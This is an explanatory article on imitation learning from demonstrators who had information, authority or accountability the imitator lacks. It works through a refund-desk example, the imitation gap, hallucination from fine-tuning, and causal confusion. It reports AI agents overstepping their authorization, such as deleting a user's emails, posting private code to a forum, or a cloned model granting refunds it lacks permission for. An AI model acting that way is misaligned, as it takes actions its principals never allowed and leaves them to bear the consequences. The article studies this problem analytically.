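# Imitating demonstrators who held authority or information the imitator lacks

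## What can a demonstrator have that the imitator lacks?

In imitation learning, a machine-learning system learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. Much of the early work trained robots and vehicles, but imitation is now also a standard step in training language models, which learn from conversations, code and office work that people have produced. These recordings often leave out what the people knew, what their employers had allowed them to do, and who would have held them accountable for a mistake. A system that copies only the recorded actions can therefore do something that was right for the person but is wrong for the system.

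### Policies, demonstrations and cloning

A policy is a rule that takes an observation and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. The observation may cover only part of the situation. For example, a camera image may show the road ahead but not the ice on it. A demonstration is a record of observations and the actions that a demonstrator, called an "expert" in much of the technical literature, took. The imitator is the model that learns to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior.

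Behavior cloning is the most direct route from demonstrations to a policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes it as learning a mapping straight from situations to actions, usually by ordinary supervised learning with the actions as labels. The best-known early example it gives is ALVINN, a 1988 driving system from Carnegie Mellon University whose neural network, with only five hidden units, turned coarse camera images into driving actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, another branch of the field, instead tries to recover the goal behind the demonstrator's behavior and then finds actions that serve it.

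Write π(a|x) for the probability that the imitator gives to action a when the record shows x. For each recorded pair, the training penalty, or loss, is

−log π(a|x)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when the model gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gave 0.5, and 3.0 when it gave 0.05. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the pairs. The loss depends only on x and a, so if an employee granted one refund with permission and another without, and the two transcripts read the same, the loss doesn't reflect the difference.

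Fine-tuning a language model on human transcripts is the same procedure, where x is the conversation so far and a is the reply that a person wrote. The model produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of the whole reply is the product of the token probabilities, and its loss is the sum of the token losses. This step is usually called supervised fine-tuning. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, present it as an algorithm that works "via Behavioral Cloning", and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explicitly equates the two.

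Demonstrations can also be actions on a computer rather than written replies. *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection for training agents that operate a computer, contains about 55 hours of video of experts using desktop software, across 10,000 tasks and 87 professional applications. It also includes cursor traces and annotations of the reasoning behind the steps. Most workplace records have no such annotations, and even an annotated click shows what someone did, not whether she was allowed to do it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models after their initial pre-training, makes the more general point that the model learns the expert's path without learning why it was good or what to do when a situation matches no example.

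Zeng and colleagues point out that minimizing the average loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of distance, between the imitator's probabilities and the expert's. They write the expert's policy as π<sup>E</sup>(·|x), which assumes that the expert acts on the same x that the model receives. This is reasonable for a question like the capital of the United States, which contains everything the expert needed to be given. The assumption usually fails for a person at work, whose policy is closer to π<sup>E</sup>(a|x, z), where z stands for everything that influenced her and that the record omits. The imitator receives only x. The usual term for z is hidden context, and any part of it that the demonstrator could use and the imitator cannot see is privileged information.

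### Information, authority and accountability

Customer service illustrates how much z can include. *The Chatbot That Inherited Your Support Team's Worst Habits*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, notes that a transcript records what a human agent did given everything she knew. Its examples include the length of the queue, the policy exceptions in force that week, the supervisor on shift, and the customer's two previous transfers. The post offers no data, but these examples are ordinary, and they are of different kinds. Some are facts about the case, while a policy exception changes what the agent may do, and the supervisor matters partly because she will see the result.

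First, a demonstrator may have facts that the imitator lacks. Suppose an employee refunds $140 because she remembers that two of the customer's earlier parcels went missing. The transcript contains only today's complaint, so the imitator has no access to the history that justified the refund. In a robotics example from Osa and colleagues, a person guides a robot around an obstacle that the robot cannot sense, and the robot learns to make the detour even where there is no obstacle. They note that a robot may also record some things more accurately than its teacher. In either case, a developer can in principle close the gap by supplying the missing facts, for example by attaching the delivery history to the ticket.

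Authority, unlike information, can't be gained by reading the same records. Suppose a colleague reads the same delivery history and agrees that the customer deserves the money. The company lets only senior staff grant refunds above $100, and he is not senior, so he should pass the ticket on. He and the first employee have the same information, but the correct action differs because the company has given them different authority. The company is their principal, meaning the person or organization on whose behalf they act.

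Under agency law, as described in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, it reasonably believes, in accordance with what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wishes it to act that way. This authority belongs to a particular agent at a particular time. It ends when the principal revokes it, or when circumstances change so that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree. A transcript still records the action after the permission has ended. Noting on the transcript that the employee was senior may be very useful in training, but it would not make the imitator senior.

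A person can have both information and authority but lack accountability, which means being answerable for an action afterwards. For example, a senior employee handling the same ticket on her last afternoon before retirement knows the history and has the company's permission, but no manager will go through her refunds with her next month. Accountability can also fall on someone who never authorized the act. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for certain wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer didn't approve them.

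Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that organizations can safely give employees discretion because other things limit it: supervision, separation of duties, professional obligations, and the prospect of losing money, a job or a reputation. An employee who is technically able and authorized to do something may still hold back because the case looks wrong or calls for a second opinion. Some of these checks can be built into software, such as a two-person sign-off rule that becomes an independent approval step, but others, such as the risk of losing a job, have no obvious equivalent for a model, which has no career to protect.

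Shajari's argument is about institutions and does not rest on measurements of how models behave. If accountable employees turn down doubtful requests, the transcripts include their refusals, and a clone will learn to refuse in similar cases. But the clone lacks the accountability that produced those refusals, which also guided the employees in cases nobody recorded. Similarly, a human agent who promises to have a problem solved by Friday can call on supervisors and colleagues to make it happen, as tianpan.co observes, while a chatbot that has learned to write the same promise may have nobody to call on.

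*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its model to behave, describes a similar gap between the model and a human employee. It gives this gap as a reason for the model to be slow to intervene on its own initiative, even on apparent evidence of fraud. The model often has less context than an employee who finds the same evidence. It may not know of an innocent explanation or an inquiry already under way, and it cannot always check a claim, take time to reflect or consult a trusted colleague. The passage concerns information and consultation more than permission, but consultation can also settle questions of permission, since an employee unsure of her authority can usually ask.

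### Why ability is not permission

The colleague at the next desk could also issue the refund, because the payment software gives him the same working button. He may have both the skill to judge what the case requires and the access to carry it out, but having both doesn't mean the company has consented. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for artificial agents, listing an agent's competencies (its powers of reasoning) separately from its authority (what it is permitted to do).

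In conventional software, the difference between access and permission is easy to overlook because administrators try to make the two match. In a well-configured system, the button is greyed out for people without permission. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that language-model agents instead receive much of their authority in ordinary sentences. Sentences are ambiguous in a way that access controls are not. An agent may have credentials for an entire mailbox when its instruction covers only one folder. When Zhang and colleagues built a test environment for such agents, they deliberately left unauthorized actions technically possible, on the principle that being able to delete the files in a workspace does not give an agent permission to delete them.

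Even in law, someone can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. Suppose the junior colleague is not allowed to approve large refunds, but the company's own statements lead a customer reasonably to believe that he is. He then has what lawyers call apparent authority, and Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that if he agrees to a refund, the company is bound by it. He has still breached his duty to the company, because the American Law Institute requires an agent to act only within its actual authority.

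These legal ideas apply to software only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a computer program cannot legally be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. So when a model exceeds its instructions, some person or company has to be accountable. According to tianpan.co, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a bereavement-fare policy that its chatbot had made up.

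### Overreach

An action is overreach when it falls outside what the principal authorized, whether or not harm follows. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user, Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some emails on its own. Although the deleted messages were promotions and Emily lost nothing, the agent overreached because she had asked only for suggestions.

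To make this testable, Zhang and colleagues write each case as an "authorization contract" that states the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and specific actions that fall outside the assignment. They judge completion and authorization separately. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it oversteps its authorization by first posting the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

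If overreach is defined by authorization rather than harm, some cases will be trivial. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an agent adds a reaction to the user's own pull request, a proposed change to a piece of software. The number of overreaches therefore doesn't measure damage. But a definition based on harm would work poorly for studying imitation. Skilled employees mostly use their authority well, so a model that copies their refunds without the same permission will often refund customers who deserved it. Nearly all of those refunds look fine if judged by harm, and the error becomes visible only when someone asks whose decision it was. Harm can also occur without overreach, as when a senior employee falls for a fraudster's story and loses the company money.

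Authority is harder to judge when the principal has said nothing, and principals rarely list everything they forbid. Under the Restatement, authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, so an action based on an honest and sensible misreading may still be authorized. Anthropic asks its model to avoid what its principals have prohibited or "would prohibit if asked", which depends on the principal's likely answer. Zhang and colleagues fix the forbidden actions in advance from documented cases, regardless of what the agent believes. The three standards can give different results for a borderline action. They would probably agree on a case in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), where an agent working for a user also scrapes training data for the company that made it. Even if the user suffers no loss, the paper counts stepping outside the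 delegation as a wrong in itself.

### The refund desk

A simple example avoids borderline cases by specifying who may do what. Customers of a company write in to ask for refunds above $100. Senior staff may grant these refunds, but junior staff may not and should escalate the request to someone who can. The company has kept transcripts of these exchanges.

| Who handles the ticket | Share of tickets | Refund | Decline | Escalate |
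|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff allowed to grant the refund | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Staff not allowed to grant it | 40% | 5% | 0% | 95% |

The numbers are made up and are not estimates for any real company. The 5% in the second row are human lapses, in which junior staff issued refunds that the software allowed but the company had not authorized.

The transcripts do not include a label showing which kind of employee is writing. Suppose also that both groups receive the same mix of requests and write in the same style, so nothing else in the text reveals the writer's position. Real transcripts would contain more clues, such as a job title in a signature or a mention of "my manager".

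The company now fine-tunes a language model on all the transcripts and uses it to handle new tickets. The model does not have permission to grant refunds above $100, so it should escalate every request for a larger refund, even when the customer plainly deserves the money. A faithful clone of the pooled transcripts, however, would refund these requests more often than it escalated them.

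## What does the imitator do when it cannot see why the demonstrator acted?

The clone in the refund example learns an average of what the two groups of staff did, weighted by how many tickets each group handled. This averaging follows from the training loss and happens whenever something missing from the record influenced the demonstrator's action.

### Why cloning produces an average

Consider all the recorded tickets that look the same to the model, and call what it sees x. The hidden context z is whether the employee who answered had permission to grant the refund. Among these tickets, the share in which staff took action a is

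p(a|x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z|x) π<sup>E</sup>(a|x, z)

Here P(z|x) is the share of the tickets with hidden context z, and π<sup>E</sup>(a|x, z) is how often a demonstrator in that context takes action a. The model can't tell the tickets apart, so it has to use a single set of probabilities, π(a|x), for all of them. Its average loss is then

−Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a|x) log π(a|x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

The term H(p) is the entropy of the recorded actions, a measure of how varied they are, and training cannot change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the recorded shares:

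π(a|x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z|x) π<sup>E</sup>(a|x, z)

For the refund desk, this gives:

- Refund: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%
- Decline: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0% = 6%
- Escalate: 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 95% = 38%

Junior employees granted unauthorized refunds on only 2% of all tickets. The clone copies the staff perfectly, yet it grants unauthorized refunds on 56% of tickets because it lacks permission to grant any. Sampling from the staff's average behavior gives the same results as picking a role at random for each ticket, with a 60% chance of acting like someone who has permission and a 40% chance of acting like someone who doesn't.

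The company can make this worse through the way it runs the model. Many systems don't sample from the model's probabilities as they stand. They lower a setting called the temperature, which favors likely outputs, or they always choose the likeliest output. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Applied to whole actions, these settings give the following results:

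| How the action is chosen | Refund | Decline | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the clone's probabilities | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| Sample at temperature 0.5 | 68% | 1% | 31% |
| Always take the likeliest action | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| What the company has authorized | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Collecting more transcripts of the same kind only brings the clone's refund share closer to 56%, when the right figure is zero. Chance typically moves the recorded share about 5 percentage points from 56% with 100 tickets, and about 0.05 points with a million.

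A larger model has the same problem. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the imitator's loss into a fitting error, which better training can reduce, and an "observation residual", which remains as long as the imitator can't distinguish cases that the demonstrator treated differently. At the refund desk, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.27 for a model that sees the employee's role and 0.86 for one that doesn't, so the observation residual is about 0.59.

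The average does change if the record contains clues, because P(z|x) depends on what the clone sees. If a formal greeting makes it 90% likely that a senior employee is writing, the clone will grant the refund 81.5% of the time after that greeting. The clue helps the clone predict what the staff did, but it also makes the clone exceed its authority more often.

### The imitation gap

The same averaging occurs when an agent takes many steps in a changing environment. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved it for an imitator that sees only an observation o = f(s) of the full state s. The function f removes whatever the imitator cannot see. Their result is

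π<sub>f</sub><sup>IL</sup>(o) = E<sub>μ</sub>[π<sup>teach</sup>(S) | f(S) = o]

When the imitator sees only an observation o, imitation learning produces the demonstrator's policy averaged over all the states that look like o, weighted by how often each state occurs in training (μ). Weihs and colleagues call the mismatch between this average and the demonstrator's policy the imitation gap. The proof assumes that the imitator can represent any policy that depends only on o, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the gap.

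They illustrate it with a gridworld, an environment made of squares. The agent starts in the middle of a row that extends N squares in each direction, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The demonstrator knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, but the imitator can see only a few squares away. Half of the demonstrations go left and half go right, so the imitator moves left or right with equal probability at every step until it can see one of the ends. A sensible agent with the same limited view would choose a direction and keep going, turning back if it found the end empty. With N = 4 and a view of one square, the imitator needs nine steps on average to come within sight of an end, compared with three for the sensible agent. With N = 20, it needs 361 steps instead of 19.

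Weihs and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional version, varying how far the demonstrator and the imitator could see. They trained each combination 25 times and ran each resulting policy on 200 episodes. Cloning was close to optimal when both could see equally far, but the clone did much worse when the demonstrator could see even slightly farther. The largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst clones.

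The clone can also do harm. In another of their examples, an agent faces four doors. One always has a reward of 1 behind it but is locked with a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. The other three are unlocked. One gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and the door with the 2 changes every episode. The demonstrator knows which door that is and opens it. A clone picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and earns −0.67 on average, when it could have earned 1 by learning the code. In the team's experiments on this task, pure imitation scored −0.59, while ADVISOR, their method for combining imitation with learning from rewards, scored 1.

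### Behavior that nobody demonstrates

The demonstrator in the door example never enters the code because she doesn't need to. If no demonstrator takes an action in any hidden context, every term in the average is zero, so the clone's probability of taking that action is also zero. Informed people skip the steps that an uninformed imitator needs, such as looking, asking and checking.

At the refund desk, every employee knows whether she may grant a large refund, so nobody needs to ask a manager. Only the model would need to ask, and no transcript shows it how. Escalation appears in the transcripts only because junior staff wrote some of them. If the company trained only on transcripts from its most experienced employees, the model would refund 90% of requests, decline 10% and never escalate.

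A real language model won't give these actions a probability of exactly zero, because other parts of its training data include people asking questions. But imitation can suppress a behavior the model already has. Dai and colleagues studied models that answer questions about small details in large images. The imitator was given the whole image, while its teacher, a copy of the same model, was given an enlarged crop of the relevant part. That part made up a median of 1.1% of the imitator's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. Before imitation training, the model used its zoom tool on every question. After training with any of four published methods, it used the tool on only 7% to 59% of questions, and it answered "yes" to false claims about the image 14 to 28 percentage points more often.

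When the researchers forced the trained models to zoom, the models still found the right region, so they had kept the skill but mostly stopped using it. Unlike in ordinary behavior cloning, the imitator wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. But the teacher never had to look for anything, so its supervision did not encourage the imitator to look.

A demonstrator with more information can be a worse model to copy, even if she makes better decisions. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review, gives an example from patient scheduling. One of the artificial experts it compares knows which patients will arrive later and almost never turns away a high-priority patient. A policy trained to copy that expert has to decide without knowing who is coming, and this mismatch hurts its performance however well it learns. *Racing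 the Clock* (2026), a study of robots that search for objects, compares an expert that knows where the object is with one that has to search room by room.

### Driving with a restricted view

Self-driving cars offer a more realistic test, since developers often train them on recordings of human drivers. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a car in dense fog that copies a driver recorded in clear weather. The driver could see far ahead and drove fast and smoothly. The car should slow down, but no recording shows a driver slowing down for fog.

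The first experiment used a maze of 13 by 13 squares, where the demonstrator always knew the location of the goal and the imitator saw only a small area around itself. The imitator performed well below the best policy available to an agent with its limited view. When both had the same view, whether full or partial, the imitator quickly reached the best possible score. This is good evidence that the difference in information caused the failure, because the task and the training method stayed the same.

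For the driving test, the researchers used the Waymax simulator, which replays real traffic recordings. They trained on 152,808 scenarios, tested on 44,097, and gave the simulated car either all the recorded sensor data or one of five restricted versions. In one version it saw only a cone extending four meters ahead, and in another it lost sight of each vehicle 70% of the time. They compared pure cloning with cloning plus a small penalty whenever the car collided or left the road in simulation.

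The penalty made the car safer in all six conditions. With the cone-shaped view, it reduced the time steps in which the car overlapped another vehicle from 5.73% to 3.70%. With a four-meter circular view, it reduced the time steps spent off the road from 2.15% to 0.77%. Grislain and colleagues found that the safer policy moved further from the human drivers' behavior only with the cone-shaped view, as one would expect if driving safely with so little vision required something the humans never did.

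The driving results are weaker evidence than the maze results. The penalty directly targeted the two outcomes the researchers measured, so it could have improved them even without an imitation gap. It also helped the car that had all the sensor data, reducing overlaps from 5.06% to 4.80%. Grislain and colleagues point out that this car still perceived the road differently from a human driver, who can hear a horn, for example. But cloned policies can also fail because small errors accumulate, and the driving test doesn't separate the two causes.

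### What the demonstrations leave unspecified

If the demonstrations don't show the missing behavior, the developer has to supply something else. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) work out what that is, using a standard puzzle in which one door hides gold and another hides a tiger. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening at the doors, which in the simplest version always reveals where the tiger is. The demonstrator already knows, so she opens the right door without listening. An imitator that copies her also doesn't listen, so it opens a door at random and earns an average of −45γ, where γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. An agent that listens first earns 10γ − 1, or almost 9.

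Their method infers from the demonstrations what the demonstrator was trying to achieve (here, reaching the gold) instead of copying actions. The developer then adds an estimate of the penalty for exploring, which in this case means listening. Finally, the method computes the best policy for an agent that has these goals and penalties but doesn't know where the tiger is.

Vuorio and colleagues argue that the problem cannot be solved without the developer's estimate, since the demonstrations don't show which kinds of exploration are safe or how large a penalty each should carry. The estimate also strongly affects the result. When the researchers made listening almost as rewarding as the gold, the agent listened for longer and found the gold more often. When they made it equally rewarding, the agent never stopped listening. When they penalized it too heavily, the agent guessed which door to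 open. In a larger gridworld, where the agent saw an image of the maze, a suitable estimate produced results similar to those from a hand-written reward, while the method without an estimate began by choosing a door at random.

The researchers simplified the algorithm's task by telling it in advance which actions counted as exploration and giving it a perfect method for updating its beliefs. An ordinary office would have neither, but the basic requirement still applies at the refund desk. Senior employees' transcripts don't show whether asking a manager takes two minutes or two days, so the company would have to tell the model when asking is worthwhile.

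### Guessing facts

A language model that imitates people often lacks facts that they knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, describe a common conjecture that imitating people in such cases teaches models to hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. They credit it to several people, including Leo Gao, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg.

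The argument applies policy averaging. A demonstrator who knows more than the model asks fewer questions than the model should, so a clone that copies how often she asks will ask too rarely. When it reaches a point where she used a fact it doesn't have, the best imitation is to pick a likely value and continue as confidently as someone who had checked. For example, a support agent who can see a customer's delivery history might write, "I can see that two of your parcels went missing." A clone without the history will sometimes write the same to a customer whose parcels all arrived. Developers could try to give the model everything the person knew, but if they forget something, the model will fill in the missing fact without alerting them. The opposite mismatch is usually less dangerous, because a model that knows more than the demonstrator will ask unnecessary questions.

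Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case in a talk that The Decoder summarized. If a model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training it to say so teaches it to give correct answers. But training it to answer "Solo" when it has never encountered the title of the Han Solo spin-off film teaches it to answer questions whether or not it knows the answer. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that the people who write the training answers can't avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. Both conclude that the model also needs reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a score for them.

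Some readers of Goldberg's essay were unconvinced. One pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in which supervised fine-tuning produced fewer hallucinations than reinforcement learning did. Another replied that this was true only of the version with 175 billion parameters. Goldberg explains what cloning rewards, but experiments are needed to measure how much this affects real models.

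Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question separately, but can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar questions. They call this a "blind guess". It is the same averaging as in the refund desk example, with the missing fact as the hidden context.

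To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward an even spread and the second model's toward B and C. In another experiment, on short trivia questions, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to say this more often as questions became harder for it. When they instead gave that answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the model said it equally often for familiar and unfamiliar ones.

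Reinforcement learning didn't automatically solve the problem. Kang and colleagues trained two models, giving each 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model that also got −3 for declining to answer learned to guess on unfamiliar questions, while the one that got zero for declining learned to decline. With four options, a random guess scores −1.75 on average, so guessing was better than declining for the first model and worse for the second.

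Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions it could already answer and questions it apparently could not. The model learned the new answers much more slowly, and as it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong. With an even mix of the two kinds of question, accuracy on test questions fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after prolonged training. When they trained the model only on new answers, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had answered reliably. Replacing the new answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline, though the model then answered fewer than 60% of the questions.

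When a model learns new facts, it seems to lose accuracy on old ones mainly through interference, in which the new facts disturb stored information about similar things. Another suggested explanation is that the model learns a general habit of giving answers without a basis in what it knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by teaching models invented facts about places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. If the models were learning to make up answers, both kinds of fact should have done similar damage. But accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points after a million facts about realistic names, and by at most 4 after a million facts about random codes.

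This weakens the case that cloned guessing explains why models forget what they knew. It doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously got right, while the "blind guess" concerns questions it could never answer.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split longer training answers into individual claims and removed those that the original model couldn't recall when tested. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen 3 4B refused only four requests, and evidence supported 36% of the claims in its biographies. With the trimmed answers, 56% of the claims were supported, but the model refused 252 requests and made about half as many supported claims in total. Some of this caution may have come from imitating refusals, since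 the method could replace a training answer with a refusal when too little of it remained. Still, the experiment supports the view that demonstrations beyond a model's knowledge encourage it to guess.

### From missing facts to missing permission

None of these fine-tuning experiments hid anyone's permission from a model. But the averaging formula applies to any unrecorded influence on the demonstrator, whether a tiger's location or an employee's spending limit. In both cases, the clone acts as if the missing condition holds, and does so about as often as it held for the people in the data. It is therefore reasonable to expect a model trained on unlabeled office records to act as if it had permissions it lacks, but this is an inference from experiments that hid facts.

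The comparison fails because a model can guess a fact correctly but cannot gain authority by guessing that it has it. A model that has never learned the title of the Han Solo film may still guess "Solo" and be right. If the refund model guesses that it has a senior employee's authority, it will be wrong, because the company has not given it that authority.

Researchers can also estimate what a model knows by asking it the same question many times, as Gekhman and colleagues did. They cannot determine its permissions with such a test, because its principal can change them without altering the model.

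Closing the gap also works differently when the imitator lacks authority rather than information. In the image experiments, one zoom gave the imitator the same view as its teacher, so it was then right to copy the teacher's answer. If the refund model looks up its own permissions, it will find that it should not do what the senior staff did. Asking, however, can change what the model is permitted to do. Listening at a door only helps the listener learn where the tiger is, but a manager who replies "yes, go ahead" gives the model authority it did not have before.

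## Why can a model learn the wrong reason for an action?

The refund clone goes wrong because the record leaves out the employee's permission. But a clone can also go wrong when the record contains everything the demonstrator relied on. The model may learn to act on something else in the record that accompanied her action without causing it, which researchers call causal confusion. Extra information helps when the model lacks facts, but it can make causal confusion worse.

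### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical neural networks learn to drive from video of a human driver's view. Model A's video shows the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B's video is the same, but with the dashboard covered. Both models predict the recorded braking well. On the road, model B brakes for pedestrians, while model A brakes only when the light is already on.

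The pedestrian is visible to both models, so model A has all the information it needs. But in the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly, and it is a much simpler pattern than a person stepping off a curb. The training loss doesn't distinguish a cause of braking from an effect. Testing model A on further recordings doesn't reveal that it relies on the light, because the light accompanies braking there too. Once model A is driving, the light stays off until the model brakes, so nothing triggers the braking.

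Causal inference has a notation for this difference. Cloning learns p(A|X), the probability of action A when the record shows X. A policy that must handle new situations needs p(A|do(X)), the probability that the driver would take action A if someone set X by hand. Suppose she brakes 10% of the time. When the light is on, the probability that she is braking is close to 100%. But if a mechanic switched the light on at random moments, she would still brake only 10% of the time.

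### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. In two control problems, MountainCar (a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill) and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), the previous action was an extra number. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it appeared as a symbol on the screen. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but replaced the extra number with random noise in the control problems and used the original screen in the Atari games.

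All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. Networks that did not receive the previous action as input approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Networks that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the demonstrator better but played the game worse.

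The researchers had deliberately added the misleading input in these tests. For a more natural case, they reproduced results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* by Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), who trained cars in the video game Grand Theft Auto V to copy the game's navigation system. The cars received a front view and an overhead view of nearby traffic. In one version, the overhead view also showed the car's recent path. Whenever a car got stuck, the navigation system took over, which counted as an intervention.

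| Input | "Perplexity" on held-out recordings | Average distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The column that Wang and colleagues label "perplexity" is the average loss, where lower is better. The car with history had a loss of 0.834, which corresponds to a typical probability of 43% for the action the navigation system took, compared with a loss of 0.989, or 37%, for the car without history. The car with history therefore predicted its demonstrator better, but it drove only about half as far between interventions. The same thing happened when the overhead view always had north at the top.

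De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion. Wang and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that cloning tends to overfit to the demonstrator's data. The figures fit both explanations because they don't show which part of the input the car was using. Collision rates also varied widely between runs.

### Searching for the true causes

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that treats each input as either a cause of the demonstrator's action or not. With n inputs, there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible sets of causes. Each set is a candidate causal graph, G, written as a list of n on/off values, one per input. MountainCar has three inputs (position, velocity and the added previous action), so it has eight candidate graphs.

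The first step is to train one network that covers all the candidates. For each training example, the computer sets the switches at random and replaces every switched-off input with zero. The network learns to predict the action from the remaining inputs and the switch settings. After training, choosing a graph produces a policy that uses only the inputs in that graph.

The second step is to choose the graph. A statistical test on the recordings failed to do this on MountainCar. The previous action carried more information about the next action (0.654 bits) than one true cause did (0.377) and almost as much as the other (0.707). Causal discovery methods usually check whether an input still predicts the action once the previous state and action are known. By this check, none of the three inputs would count as a cause of the demonstrator's actions, because the car's position and velocity follow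 almost entirely from the moment before.

The researchers therefore used new evidence, which they collected in two ways:

- **Trial runs.** The computer picks a graph, runs its policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each input helps or hurts, and the computer tries promising graphs more often.
- **Expert queries.** The computer runs a mixture of the candidate policies and finds the situations where they disagree most. The expert says what she would do in those situations, and the computer favors graphs whose policies match her answers.

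On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs revealed the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. Expert queries also revealed them, though the final scores were lower. DAgger, a method in which an expert repeatedly labels situations the model has reached, needed far more answers than these queries did, with hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

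The Atari games were harder because an image has no ready-made list of possible causes, so the researchers trained another network to summarize each frame in 30 or 50 numbers. With those as inputs, trial runs raised scores on Pong and UpNDown to match networks that had never seen the previous action, and also helped on Enduro. Expert queries didn't work on Atari. A policy can agree with an expert on nearly every frame of Pong and still miss the ball, and the researchers suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the game's reward.

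The method also needs inputs that separate causes from misleading cues. Mathematically mixing MountainCar's three inputs lowered the score from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Trial runs also require a safe place to fail and a reward that reflects what the developer wants.

### The copycat problem

In all these tests, the misleading input was the previous action or something that revealed it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a recording has 100 time steps, and the driver waits at a red light for 60 of them before driving off. A policy that repeats the previous action makes only one wrong prediction on this recording, when the driver starts to move, but if it controlled a real car stopped at the light, it would never drive off.

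Wen and colleagues expected the problem to arise when consecutive actions are similar and the model can work out the previous one from what it sees. They tested this on six simulated robots, hiding the robots' velocities and giving each clone two successive observations so that it could in principle work out how fast it was moving. Then they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If the clones were repeating their own previous actions, they would be easier to predict than the demonstrator, and they were on all six robots. On Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the demonstrator and 0.0011 for the clone. The more predictable a clone was compared with its demonstrator, the less reward it tended to earn. Some clones controlling a simulated cheetah never started moving.

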